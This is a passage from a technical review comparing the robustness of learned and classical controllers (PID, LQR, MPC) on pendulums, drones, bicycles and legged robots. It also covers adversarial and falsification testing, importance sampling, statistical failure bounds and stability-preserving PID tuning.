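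On a real bicycle, the policy succeeded in 95% of trials, and the largest lean it could correct fell from 27.8 to 20.1 degrees. The classical controllers could not balance the real bicycle at all. All the controllers had to run on the hardware unchanged from simulation, and under that rule the policy was clearly less brittle. But it had been trained on masses from 15 to 45 kilograms and a range of tyre friction, while the classical gains suited one nominal bicycle. In practice, an engineer would also adjust two or three PID gains on the real machine, which is much easier than retraining a network there.

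### Learning or richer sensing

A learned policy may also outperform a PID controller because it receives more measurements. Liu and Huang (2025), in *Rich State Observations Empower Reinforcement Learning to Surpass PID*, tested this in simulation. A drone holds up one end of a beam by a rope and must bring a ball on the beam to rest at a target. A lower-level controller flies the drone, and the controller under test adjusts only its vertical speed. The PID controller used the ball's position error and the first and second differences of that error. The policy also received the ball's velocity, the beam's angle and rotation rate, the drone's vertical speed and the policy's own previous command.

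Liu and Huang tuned the PID gains by hand and found that the system oscillated whatever gains they chose. Limiting the drone's vertical speed weakened the oscillation but did not remove it, so they tested PID under three limits. They ran 1,000 test episodes and counted those that ended with the ball within a centimetre of the target. They then trained further policies that received only the PID controller's three inputs.

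| Limit on vertical speed | PID | Policy with PID's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 100% | 90% |
| 0.3 m/s | 61% | 36% |
| 0.5 m/s | 14% | 7% |

The policy with all eight inputs succeeded every time without any such limit and settled in 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for the best PID controller. Liu and Huang conclude that its advantage came from the extra measurements, not from better gains or a nonlinear response.

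The experiment does not quite establish this. A network with PID's three inputs can represent the PID law almost exactly, so it scored lower because training failed to find a controller as good as the hand-tuned one. Liu and Huang also did not give the extra measurements to a classical controller, which might have used them just as well. For example, a controller that reads only the pendulum's angle leaves it swinging endlessly, but a PD law that also reads a velocity sensor stops the swinging without any learning.

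Differences in sensing do not explain every win by a learned policy. In the ball-catching task, Kunapuli and colleagues trained a second policy that received only the motion of the drone's centre of mass, as the PD controller did. With 0.79 seconds available, it caught 72% of the balls, more than twice as many as the PD controller. The researchers suspect that the cascaded structure limits the PD controller, which first chooses an acceleration and then tilts the drone to produce it. The policy, by contrast, can choose thrust and rotation together.

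### Changing the plant after training

Another test by Kunapuli and colleagues provides the most direct evidence of brittleness. Real propellers take time to change speed and have a top speed. The researchers optimised one pair of controllers in a simulator without these limits and another pair in a simulator with them, then flew all four with the limits present.

| Simulator used for training or tuning | Learned policy: position error (m) | Cascaded PD with feedforward: position error (m) |
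|---|---|---|
| Without motor lag and saturation | 0.856 | 0.234 |
| With motor lag and saturation | 0.164 | 0.183 |

With ideal motors, the policy's error had been 0.119 metres and the PD controller's 0.158 metres. The unmodelled motors multiplied the policy's error by seven and the PD controller's by one and a half. Kunapuli and colleagues attribute the policy's failure to its nearly on-off commands, which a slow motor cannot follow. Once the simulator included the motors, the policy was again slightly more accurate than the PD controller. The policy was accurate only if the designer knew about the motors beforehand, while the PD gains worked tolerably without that knowledge. The test was run in simulation and assumed no delay between the controller and the motors.

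When the drone's mass, inertia and thrust varied over a 20% range, a policy trained without such variation lost about 0.9 points of reward, while the PD controller lost about 1.4. Neither controller's position error rose by more than 5%. Training the policy over a 40% range lowered its position error to 0.113 metres, but choosing the PD gains over the same range raised the PD controller's error to 0.216 metres. The PD controller had eight fixed gains, which left it little room to adapt, and it lacked an integral term, the usual way to correct for an unknown weight.

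Hardware experiments show the same sensitivity to motor lag. In *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition*, Mandralis, Murray and Gharib (2025) compared a learned policy with model predictive control (MPC) on a 5.5-kilogram drone that folds its propellers sideways in mid-air and lands on them as wheels. Ordinary cascaded PID controllers had failed at this maneuver in earlier work. The policy worked on the real drone only after its training included motor lag and a 20-millisecond observation delay. The MPC controller did not account for either effect, but it worked on its first transfer to the drone. With the added training, the policy landed more gently than MPC, at 0.5 m/s compared with 1.0 m/s, but rolled more from side to side during the descent.

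In simulation, Mandralis and colleagues tested each controller by pushing the drone sideways with 64 combinations of force and direction. The policy landed almost perfectly until the force reached five or six times the full thrust of one propeller, which was at least 25 times the strongest push in its training. Beyond that, it failed. MPC had no region of near-perfect recovery and often hit the ground too hard, but it coped with some of the larger pushes that made the policy fail.

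The learned policy did better than MPC, reversing the earlier result, when the four propellers were set to different strengths between 80% and 110% of normal. The policy had trained only with equal changes to all four, yet it recovered from considerable pushes, while MPC failed in almost every test. An MPC controller that estimated the fault and corrected its model would probably do much better.

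In earlier simulations using *safe-control-gym*, Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) found that changing a pole's length had the opposite effect. They balanced the pole on a cart with LQR, a version of MPC that corrects its model from data, and policies trained by reinforcement learning. The change in length affected the two model-based controllers less than the ordinary learned policies. Randomizing the pole's length during training made a policy more robust to such changes. Another policy, trained against adversaries that disturbed its commands, tolerated command noise well but was less robust to a change in pole length.

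Later tests with the same software show that a policy can fail suddenly. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) added constant forces and short impulses of increasing size to a cart-pole. Scores fell sharply once a policy could no longer keep the pole up. A policy trained with PPO, for example, kept its score until the constant error in the cart's force exceeded 5 newtons. These tests did not include a classical controller, but classical controllers can also fail suddenly. With a torque limit of 5, the PD-controlled pendulum returns to upright from a tilt of 30 degrees but falls from a tilt of 31.

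In Glossop's tests, the SAC algorithm sometimes scored higher than the others under large disturbances because its pole fell sooner, which changed the number of steps over which the score was averaged. A higher score therefore did not always indicate greater robustness. Counting falls separately would avoid this problem.

### Pushing legged robots

The strongest evidence in favour of learning comes from legged robots, although the baseline is MPC in each case. In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026) pushed a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2 in six directions, including up and down. Each push instantly changed the robot's velocity by one of ten amounts from 0.5 to 5 m/s, giving 60 conditions. They ran each controller 100 times per condition and counted the runs in which the robot stayed up for 5.5 seconds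 after the push.

| Controller | Survival |
|---|---|
| MPC with a model-based whole-body controller | 50.35% |
| Policy that sends joint targets to PD loops | 54.01% |
| Policy that sends footholds, forces and timing to a model-based whole-body controller | 77.29% |

The whole-body controller in the first and last rows computes joint torques 500 times a second, subject to the robot's equations of motion and the limits of friction. The best system replaced only the planning layer above it with a network. It survived every push of up to 2 m/s. For pushes to the left, half the runs failed at 2.26 m/s with MPC and at 4.19 m/s with the network. The test used the same six directions as training but went well beyond the training maximum of 3 m/s. When Banuş and colleagues retrained the system without control over foot placement, survival dropped by 11 percentage points, more than when they removed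 any other part of the network's output.

The joint-target policy followed a published training recipe that did not include this test's series of increasingly strong pushes. Banuş and colleagues caution that a similar policy trained for the test could do better, so the 54% result is not a limit of the approach. Survival also does not establish stability, because a robot that stays up but never returns to its commanded speed still counts as a success. All the controllers completed every run without pushes, so a test of ordinary walking would not have shown the differences between them.

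The gap was wider on MOBIUS, a 10.3-kilogram robot that can walk on two legs or crawl on four limbs. In *MOBIUS*, Schperberg, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) gave the standing robot increasingly strong 0.1-second pushes until it failed. The MPC controller failed at a velocity change of about 0.05 m/s, while the learned policy remained stable up to 0.25 m/s. They attribute the MPC controller's failure to the difficulty of modelling a robot whose forearms are 55% heavier than its lower body. When the robot crawled, which is much more stable, the two controllers followed commanded velocities about equally well. The policy also relied on classical PID loops, which ran 300 times a second to track the joint positions it output.

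### Which comparisons test brittleness

The results for the underwater robot and the ball on the beam, the bicycle's success rates in simulation, and the industrial benchmark's tests with random inputs all compare average performance in the conditions each controller was designed for. The comparisons below provide evidence about brittleness because they went beyond the conditions in which at least one of the controllers was trained or tuned.

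| Condition | Classical baseline | Did better | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodelled motor lag and saturation | Cascaded PD with feedforward | Classical | Kunapuli and colleagues |
| Varied mass, inertia and thrust | Cascaded PD with feedforward | Learned | Kunapuli and colleagues |
| Transfer to a real bicycle | PID and LQR | Learned | Liu and colleagues |
| Unequal propeller strengths | MPC | Learned | Mandralis and colleagues |
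| Largest pushes on a folding drone | MPC | Classical | Mandralis and colleagues |
| Changed pole length | LQR and MPC | Classical | Yuan and colleagues |
| Pushes of up to 5 m/s on four legs | MPC | Learned, with a model-based layer | Banuş and colleagues |
| Pushes on a standing biped | MPC | Learned | Schperberg and colleagues |

These results don't support a general claim that learned controllers are more brittle than classical ones. Several policies withstood forces far beyond those in their training, and the clearest failures followed changes in how the plant responds to a command. Only three of the eight rows involve PID or PD, and the researchers didn't tune the classical controller on hardware in any of those three. The tests used conditions that the researchers chose in advance or drew at random, and only the industrial benchmark also searched for inputs that would make a controller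 fail.

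## Testing for rare failures

Trials with random or hand-picked disturbances measure how a controller performs in ordinary use, but they rarely reveal a failure that needs an unlucky combination of events. Engineers can look for such failures with a search algorithm that varies the disturbances within realistic limits, measures how close the robot came to falling, and uses the result to choose more severe disturbances.

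### Why random trials miss failures

Suppose the standard PD controller, with a torque limit of 5, is holding the pendulum upright against a push that changes 50 times a second, each time to a random value between −3 and 3. These pushes mostly cancel out, so the typical tilt is only about 0.02 rad, and a thousand trials would almost certainly all succeed. But a constant push of 3, which is within the same range, makes the rod fall. The motor saturates after about half a second, and after a little over a second the rod can't recover even if the push stops.

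A second of pushes is a list of 50 numbers between −3 and 3, or a point in a 50-dimensional cube. The lists that bring the rod down within about a second lie near two opposite corners, where the pushes are all close to 3 or all close to −3. A random push has a one in ten chance of being between 2.4 and 3, so the chance of 50 such pushes in a row is 1 in 10^50.

A directed search reaches the corner quickly because the rod's tilt provides feedback long before the rod falls. The search can change a few pushes, keep the change if the largest tilt grows, and repeat. An engineer would hardly need the search for a PD loop, since a constant push is an obvious thing to try. The worst sequence for a walking policy is much harder to guess, because it may depend on which foot is on the ground and what the network does at that moment.

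### Learned adversaries

One way to run the search is to train a second policy, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* used a related method that learns a model of how the simulated robot moves, then uses it to plan the attack. These attacks drove walkers and humanoids into unsafe states more efficiently than attacks without a model.

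Before attacking the policy from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, Shi and colleagues compared a learned adversary with ordinary push tests on a simple policy that walked a simulated ANYmal forwards on flat ground at 0.4 m/s. The adversary could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. It lost a point for every step the robot stayed up, and earned smaller rewards for tilting the body, shaking it and driving the joints past their torque limits.

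The four ordinary tests used the same range of forces:

- a constant push of random size and direction
- a new random push every two seconds
- a push of maximum strength in a new random direction every two seconds
- a single random impact lasting 0.2 seconds

None of them made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary made it fall every time.

People did little better than the random tests. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to make the same simulated robot fall, using joysticks that controlled the pushes and part of the robot's walking command. Three succeeded, and the robot stayed up against them for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. An adversary limited to five changes a second, with no access to the joint measurements, needed 1.4 seconds.

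The policy from the Subterranean Challenge was harder to make fall. Here the adversary could change the commanded velocity by up to 0.5 m/s, add an error of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its orientation, and push each foot with up to 15 newtons. Within these limits, no single kind of disturbance made the robot fall, but any two together did. An adversary that used only commands and orientation errors also made the real robot fall on flat ground. When Shi and colleagues scaled the orientation error down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both simulation and hardware tests.

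An error of 3 degrees is plausible, because Shi and colleagues checked the robot's own orientation estimate against a motion-capture system and found peak errors of almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor. Real errors drift, but an adversary trained in the usual way switches between its limits, as many learned controllers do. Shi and colleagues therefore penalised a bound on the adversary's Lipschitz constant, which made its errors change smoothly.

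The adversary's reward strongly affects which failures it finds. With the obvious choice, the negative of the walking policy's own reward, the adversary never made the robot fall. It learned to make the robot walk badly, with poor speed tracking and high torques, because this reduced the policy's reward more than a fall did. A search that finds no falls can therefore mean that the adversary was trained with the wrong reward.

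### Retraining on the failures found

Shi and colleagues then continued training the Subterranean Challenge policy, replacing the random disturbances with the learned adversary in 5% of cases. A new adversary, trained against the improved policy, could no longer make it fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. On four kinds of terrain, the policy's average error in following velocity commands rose by at most 0.008 m/s.

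Shi and colleagues kept the share of attacks low because too many can make a policy overcautious. One round of retraining may not be enough. In a demonstration with the simpler policy, they first trained it without sideways pushes, and the first adversary learned to push the robot to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted those pushes but still fell to the right, a weakness that a second adversary found. Each adversary usually settles on one strategy, so it is encouraging when a new one fails to find a weakness, but this doesn't rule out others.

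Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to make the attacks more selective in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*. They argue that a policy under constant attack learns to be defensive all the time instead of correcting its weak points. They therefore penalized the adversary for every step on which it interfered, so it learned to wait until the robot was vulnerable. After alternating between training the adversary and the policy, they report that a real Unitree G1 humanoid crossed difficult terrain and followed agile motions more reliably.

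The gains from training with an adversary can be modest. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), a two-legged robot under a constant force on its torso fell after an average of 9.71 seconds with this training and 8.48 seconds without it.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) compares average rewards under random disturbances with those under learned attacks of the same maximum size. The tests use two standard simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. SA and BAR are training methods intended to make policies robust.

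| Robot and training method | Undisturbed | Random disturbance | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary PPO | 3,081 | 2,923 | 79 |
| Hopper, BAR | 3,684 | 3,692 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d, ordinary PPO | 4,662 | 4,628 | 336 |
| Walker2d, SA | 4,875 | 4,907 | 997 |

An engineer who tested only with random disturbances would conclude that they barely affect the ordinary policies. Robust training raised the worst result considerably in both cases, but that result was still well under half the reward without disturbances.

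A designer can also search for difficult surroundings rather than difficult disturbances. *FCTS* (2026) uses a legged robot's failures to generate new obstacle courses, retrains the policy on them and repeats the process, keeping several lines of retraining in a search tree. Each new policy is also trained on terrain from earlier rounds so that it forgets fewer of its existing skills.

Such guidance matters more as a policy improves, because random trials produce fewer failures to learn from. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) started with a walking policy for the four-legged Unitree Go2 that failed in 3.58 of every 10,000 simulated runs. Retraining on random terrain lowered the rate to 3.57 at best. They then trained a network to predict the risk of failure and used it to select harder terrain.

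Six rounds of this guided retraining lowered the failure rate to 2.43 in 10,000. The two kinds of retraining also differed in their settings and amount of data, so the choice of terrain may not explain the whole difference. The robot used the retrained policy only where the predicted risk was high and the original policy elsewhere, and a better threshold for switching lowered the rate to 1.47 in 10,000. He and colleagues kept the original policy because training that concentrates on failures can harm ordinary performance. On one set of manipulation tasks, the retrained policy alone failed in 2.13% of runs, compared with 1.87% for the original.

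### Falsification against a formal requirement

Falling is easy to define as a failure, but an engineer may also require a robot to settle within three seconds or never exceed a certain speed. Falsification is a search for an input that makes the robot violate such a requirement, which must be written precisely. These requirements are usually written in signal temporal logic, which combines inequalities about measured signals with terms such as "always" and "eventually" that apply over stated periods.

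Each requirement comes with a number, the robustness value, which is positive if a run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. Suppose the pendulum must always stay within 0.5 rad of upright for ten seconds. The robustness value is then

ρ = 0.5 − max |x(t)|

If the limit is 0.5 rad, a run that peaks at 0.1 rad has a score ρ of 0.4, and one that reaches 0.6 rad has a score of −0.1. An "always" requirement is scored at the worst moment of the run, and an "eventually" requirement at the best. If a run has to meet two requirements, its score is the lower of the two. Falsification then becomes an optimization problem, in which an algorithm varies the starting state and the disturbances to bring ρ below zero.

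The score can be awkward to search over because it depends only on the worst moment of the run and can change abruptly when a different moment becomes the worst. Most tools therefore treat the simulator as a black box. They describe each input by a few values that they interpolate over time, run the simulation and use the scores to choose the next values to try.

When the controller is a neural network, a search for failures can also use the network's internal behaviour. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI, a tool for plants with neural network controllers. One part looks for inputs that produce new behaviour inside the network, and another makes small changes to the most promising inputs to lower the robustness value. This reduces the risk of repeatedly searching one region while a failure lies elsewhere.

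The newest search method uses a language model. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) give the model the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of earlier simulations, including the moment when the robustness value was lowest. The model then proposes the next input. On 14 of the 21 requirements in a standard set, this method needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools.

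On six requirements, the language model usually succeeded with its first simulation. A numerical optimizer has no information to guide it before its first result, whereas a language model can use the meanings of the variable names. For example, one requirement says that a car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds, and full throttle with no braking is enough to violate it. This advantage may be smaller for a walking policy, because its worst input sequence is harder to describe in words.

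### Searches against classical controllers

A small, well-chosen sequence can also defeat a controller that isn't a neural network. Shi and colleagues attacked a model predictive controller on a simulated four-legged Unitree A1, using the same reward and the same limits on commands and orientation errors as for the Subterranean Challenge policy, and the robot also fell. The experiment doesn't show which controller would survive the larger attack.

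Song and colleagues provide the most even comparison, because they ran the same four falsification algorithms on the classical and learned controllers of their industrial benchmark. Each algorithm had 30 attempts of up to 300 simulations at breaking a hard safety requirement. The results differed sharply between plants:

- The PID controller of the steam condenser failed on the first simulation in every attempt. None of the algorithms broke the three learned controllers.
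- On the water tank, one algorithm broke the PID controller in all 30 attempts, after about six simulations on average, and never broke the learned ones.
- In automatic parking, no algorithm broke the model predictive controller, while both learned controllers failed on the first simulation every time.
- In lane keeping, the algorithms broke the model predictive controller and three of the four learned controllers.

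The PID results probably reflect the same brief overshoots as in the random tests, which better tuning might have removed.

Tests that found no failures in learned controllers should also be read with caution. On an engine's fuel system, one falsification algorithm made the policy trained with PPO fail in every attempt, after about seven simulations, while two others never made it fail in 300 simulations. The policy would have looked safe to an engineer who used only one of those two. Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsification tools, designed for classical controllers, do not work well enough on learned ones.

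Searches on robots have covered learned and classical controllers less evenly. The adversarial studies of 2025 described above attacked learned policies, so they can't show whether a well-tuned PID loop would have withstood the same attacks. A PID loop needs less searching when its motor doesn't saturate and the plant is close to linear, because an engineer can then calculate the worst disturbance directly, as with the H-infinity norm. Saturation, friction and changing contacts remove this advantage, and a classical controller on a legged robot faces all three.

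### Importance sampling

A search can show that a failure exists, but not how likely it is. Engineers can estimate the probability directly by counting failures in random trials, but this takes many trials if failures are rare. To measure a failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate, an engineer would need about 280,000 trials.

Importance sampling reduces the number by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. If p(s) is the probability of a condition s in normal use and q(s) is its probability in the test, each failure counts with the weight w(s) = p(s)/q(s). The estimate from N trials is

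P ≈ (1/N) Σ w(s_i) f_i

where f_i is 1 if trial i failed and 0 if it did not. A condition that the test makes a hundred times more common than it really is counts for a hundredth of a failure.

Suppose the pendulum starts in a dangerous corner of its state space, far from upright and moving outwards, once in 1,000 trials, and falls in 40% of those cases. The true failure rate is 0.0004, so 1,000 ordinary trials would most likely contain no falls. If the engineer instead draws half of the trials from the corner, the pendulum starts there about 500 times and falls about 200 times. Each of these falls has a weight of about 1/500, which gives the correct estimate of (200 × 1/500) / 1,000 = 0.0004.

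The other half of the trials can reveal failures the engineer did not expect. If every trial came from the corner, the test would miss any failures elsewhere, and the estimate would be too low. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that the method can fail if the test distribution does not cover the conditions that matter. With the mixture, a failure outside the corner has a weight of two, so no single trial can dominate the result.

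Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use such a mixture and derive an upper bound on the failure rate that holds for a finite number of trials. They applied their method to a simulated quadrotor with a PD controller. The quadrotor had to stay below 1.5 metres and, after the first second, above 0.92 metres. From 100 million ordinary simulations, they estimated that it failed in 1.37% of cases. With a million trials, their method gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for ordinary sampling.

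The improvement is small here partly because a failure rate above 1% is not very rare. The experiment also shows that a PD controller can have rare failures too. All the starting states in the experiment had angles within 0.05 rad of zero, so none was extreme.

In importance sampling, uneven weights can make a test less informative than its number of trials suggests. He et al. used the method to test a real robot arm that picked up a banana. A few of the 50 trials had large weights, so the full set gave only about as much information as 12 equally weighted trials.

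### What clean trials prove

If a controller passes every trial, the estimate of its failure rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the true rate is p, the chance that N independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/N

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean trials, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. The confidence describes the procedure: a controller with a higher failure rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6/N. If one of the 1,000 trials fails, the 95% bound rises to 0.47%.

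The rule of three needs no model of the controller, so it is as valid for a network with a million weights as for a PID loop. But to show with 95% confidence that a robot falls less than once in 100,000 runs, an engineer needs about 300,000 runs without a fall, and a better network design can't reduce that number.

The bound applies only to the conditions sampled in the trials. Shi and colleagues' robot stayed upright through 1,000 trials of ordinary pushes, which implies a failure rate below 0.3% for pushes of that kind, but it fell in every trial with the adversary. These results are consistent because the adversary's sequences almost never occur among random pushes. If the robot works where such sequences are more common, the 0.3% bound no longer applies.

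The trials must also be independent of the training. Suppose an engineer finds a failure, retrains the policy until it passes that case, and repeats the same 1,000 tests. A clean result then shows only that the policy can handle those 1,000 cases, so the engineer needs new trials to get a valid bound on the failure rate.

### Conformal and scenario bounds

Counting failures ignores how close the successful runs came to failing. Conformal prediction uses a score from each run, such as the pendulum's largest tilt. If a new run comes from the same conditions as N earlier ones, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among all N + 1 scores, so the chance that it exceeds every earlier score is at most 1/(N + 1). If the largest tilt in 999 runs was 0.31 rad, the next run has at most a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding it.

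The conformal figure looks three times as good as the 3/N rule's, but it is an average over all the sets of 999 runs the engineer might have collected, including unlucky ones in which the largest tilt was unusually small. To be 95% confident in the particular set collected, the engineer must again allow about 0.3%.

The scenario approach, which Dietrich and colleagues mention among the established methods, covers choices that the engineer makes after seeing the data. Suppose the engineer wants limits on both the pendulum's tilt and its speed, and chooses the smallest pair of limits that contains all N runs. More generally, if the choice involves d adjustable numbers and the optimization problem is convex, the probability that the true violation rate exceeds ε is at most

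Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. For one adjustable number, this is (1 − ε)^N, which gives the 3/N rule. For the two limits on the pendulum, 1,000 runs give a bound of 0.47% with 95% confidence. The bound grows with d because a more flexible choice can fit the sampled runs more closely without suiting new ones.

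The formula is therefore of little use for a network's weights. A policy with 100,000 weights would need more than 100,000 scenarios before the bound became informative, and training a network is not a convex problem anyway. The practical solution is to train the policy on some scenarios and then test it, unchanged, on new ones.

### A statistically verified policy on hardware

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, built such a test into the training of policies for a cart-pole and a quadrotor. Their starting point was a linear controller with a mathematical proof of safety, under a simplified model, for an ellipsoid of starting states. The procedure then repeated four steps:

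1. Train a network on sampled starting states and disturbances, until it keeps the plant within stated limits on position, angle and speed in all of them.
2. Test it on new random samples.
3. If any sample breaks a limit, add it to the training set and retrain.
4. If the test is clean, enlarge the ellipsoid along one axis and start again.

A policy passed if the test showed with 99% confidence that it would break a limit in at most 1% of cases. If the number of trials were fixed in advance, 459 trials with no violations would be enough to show this.

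The final regions were 6.14 times as large by volume as the linear controller's proven region for the cart-pole and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. The quadrotor's figure is much larger because its state has twelve dimensions and the cart-pole's has four. Both figures correspond to an average increase of about 57% per dimension. The linear controller may also work outside its proven region, since a proof can be conservative.

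Curcio and colleagues ran the same test on policies trained with SAC and three safer variants of it, all with domain randomization. The percentages are the estimated shares of simulated runs that broke a limit.

| Training method | Cart-pole, initial region | Cart-pole, enlarged | Quadrotor, initial region | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
| SAC, reward based on a Lyapunov function | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
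| SAC, adjustable penalty for broken limits | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC correction added to the linear controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |
| Curcio and colleagues' method | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the SAC policies had converged to similar average rewards, so their training curves did not show these differences. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because only that method trained on the failures that the test found. A failure can also be a broken limit without a crash, such as moving the cart-pole's cart more than 0.35 metres from the centre.

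On the real machines, the researchers compared their policies with the linear controller. They had no separate PID baseline, but on the cart-pole a linear controller of this kind has the same form as two PD loops that share a motor, one acting on the pole's angle and the other on the cart's position. Its designers chose the gains to satisfy the proof, which may have made it slower. The linear controller took 19 to 20 seconds to settle without disturbances, while a verified policy trained with noise in its observations and commands took less than two.

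Training with noise made a large difference. A policy that passed the same verification test but was trained without noise took 14 to 19 seconds to settle. In one cart-pole test with a powerful fan, it did not settle within the 20-second trial, while the linear controller settled in 2.4 seconds. On the quadrotor, the linear controller failed in the fan's wind, but both verified policies completed the course, and the one trained with noise flew more smoothly.

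These results also show that a statistical guarantee obtained in simulation may not hold under other conditions. Policies from the first stage of training had passed the test for the initial region, but the one trained without noise failed to stabilise the cart-pole in the deployment comparison, and neither first-stage quadrotor policy completed its course in a more detailed simulator. The 1% bound applies only to the simulator, disturbances and run length used in the test, and all three can differ on a real robot.

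Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. A policy that breaks a limit in slightly more than 1% of cases has up to a 1% chance of passing one test. If 50 such policies were tested in turn, the chance that at least one passed could reach about 40%. Curcio and colleagues test again after each round of retraining and each enlargement, so a final test with new samples and a stricter confidence level would make the result more secure. The 1% limit is also lenient for a robot that works all day. The Go2 policy of He and colleagues had a failure rate about 28 times lower than that limit before they began to improve it.

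## Controllers built so that stability is preserved

A designer can restrict what training may change so that every possible resulting controller keeps the loop stable or stays close to one that does. A statistical test, by contrast, covers only one finished policy. Tighter restrictions make stability easier to prove but limit what the controller can learn.

### Learning only the PID gains

The simplest restriction is to keep the PID law and let training choose the gains. On the pendulum, an algorithm could search freely within the exact region of stabilizing gains, and as long as the motor did not saturate, a bad choice would reduce performance without causing instability. On most plants nobody knows this region in advance, so the algorithm has to keep the system stable while it searches.

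Sharma, Suttle and Sivaranjani (2025), in *Globally Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning with PID Control Policies*, give a convergence proof for linear plants. They treat the accumulated error as an extra state variable, which turns PID tuning into an LQR problem with only three adjustable numbers. Their algorithm fits a linear model to recorded motion, calculates how the cost J changes with each gain, and moves the gains downhill. If the model is exact and the first gains are stable, then after t steps

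J_t − J* ≤ κ^t (J_0 − J*)

where J* is the lowest possible cost and κ is below one. A second version needs no model, but it tunes only PI controllers, because the effect of the derivative gain depends on the plant's equations.

The theorem's guarantee is stronger than an engineer should rely on, because some linear plants have several separate regions of stable PID gains, and a downhill search that starts in one cannot cross to another. The starting gains may therefore matter more than the theorem implies. In simulations of a chemical reactor and a hospital building, both algorithms learned to track a setpoint with far fewer samples than PPO.

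On a nonlinear plant, gains can be optimal for the training cost and still unsafe. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues trained three PID gains to minimise the cost of a single time step. They proved that gradient descent reaches the unique best gains from any initial gains, but they proved stability only near the setpoint. When they ran the best gains in a closed loop on a nonlinear example, the system diverged for 0.52% of random initial states.

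Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, tuned a PID controller for a real tank whose water level depends on a pump. The policy's four weights were the three PID gains and one for anti-windup. It trained on the tank, without a simulator, and the control software could return to known stable gains if tracking became too poor. Performance levelled off after about ten setpoint changes, or 40 minutes. The table compares the average of three training runs with SIMC, a model-based tuning rule, and Accutune III, a commercial auto-tuner. The last column is the distance to the critical point at which instability begins, calculated from a fitted model.

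| Tuning method | Accumulated absolute error | Overshoot | Settling time (s) | Distance to critical point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 39.3 | 6.4% | 127 | 0.76 |
| SIMC | 47.7 | 7.8% | 215 | 0.80 |
| Accutune III | 54.1 | 9.1% | 160 | 0.71 |

The learned gains tracked best and lost little robustness. But Accutune III needed only about ten minutes to tune, and trying bad gains on a water tank carries little risk.

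Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu (2022) automate the return to safe gains in *Stability-preserving automatic tuning of PID control with reinforcement learning*. They first run a cautious, stable PID controller and record its total squared error as a benchmark. During each later trial, a supervisor adds up the squared error and switches to the cautious controller once the sum exceeds the benchmark. In simulations of a slow process with a ten-second delay, the learning algorithm tried many unstable gains during training, but the supervisor replaced them in time.

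Their stability proof assumes that the cautious controller can still recover when it takes over. Suppose a trial sets both pendulum gains to zero, and the benchmark is the standard PD controller's total from the same start. From 0.1 rad, the supervisor switches after about 0.27 seconds, when the rod leans 0.14 rad, and the PD loop recovers. From 0.4 rad, the rod is already beyond 0.54 rad at the switch, and a motor with a torque limit of 5 cannot bring it back.

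### Why switching between stable gains can be unstable

Lakhani and colleagues keep the gains fixed throughout each trial, partly because fast switching can destabilise a loop even if every set of gains is stable on its own. For the pendulum with kd at 5 and no delay, a fixed kp of either 20 or 200 brings the rod to rest. But the loop can become unstable if kp is 20 while the rod moves away from upright and 200 while it moves back.

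The weak gain lets the rod swing far out, and the strong gain then drives it back hard. Raising kp by 180 at the outermost point adds 90x² to the energy stored in the loop, just as stiffening a stretched spring would. Lowering kp at upright removes none of this energy, because x is zero there. For small tilts, each half-swing takes about 0.47 seconds, and the rod passes upright 34% faster than the time before, despite the damping.

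Slow switching avoids this. Suppose that, under every set of gains, the size of the state after t seconds is at most m e^(−αt) times its initial size. The factor m allows for a temporary increase before the decay. If the controller keeps each set for longer than ln(m)/α seconds, the state is smaller at every switch than at the one before.

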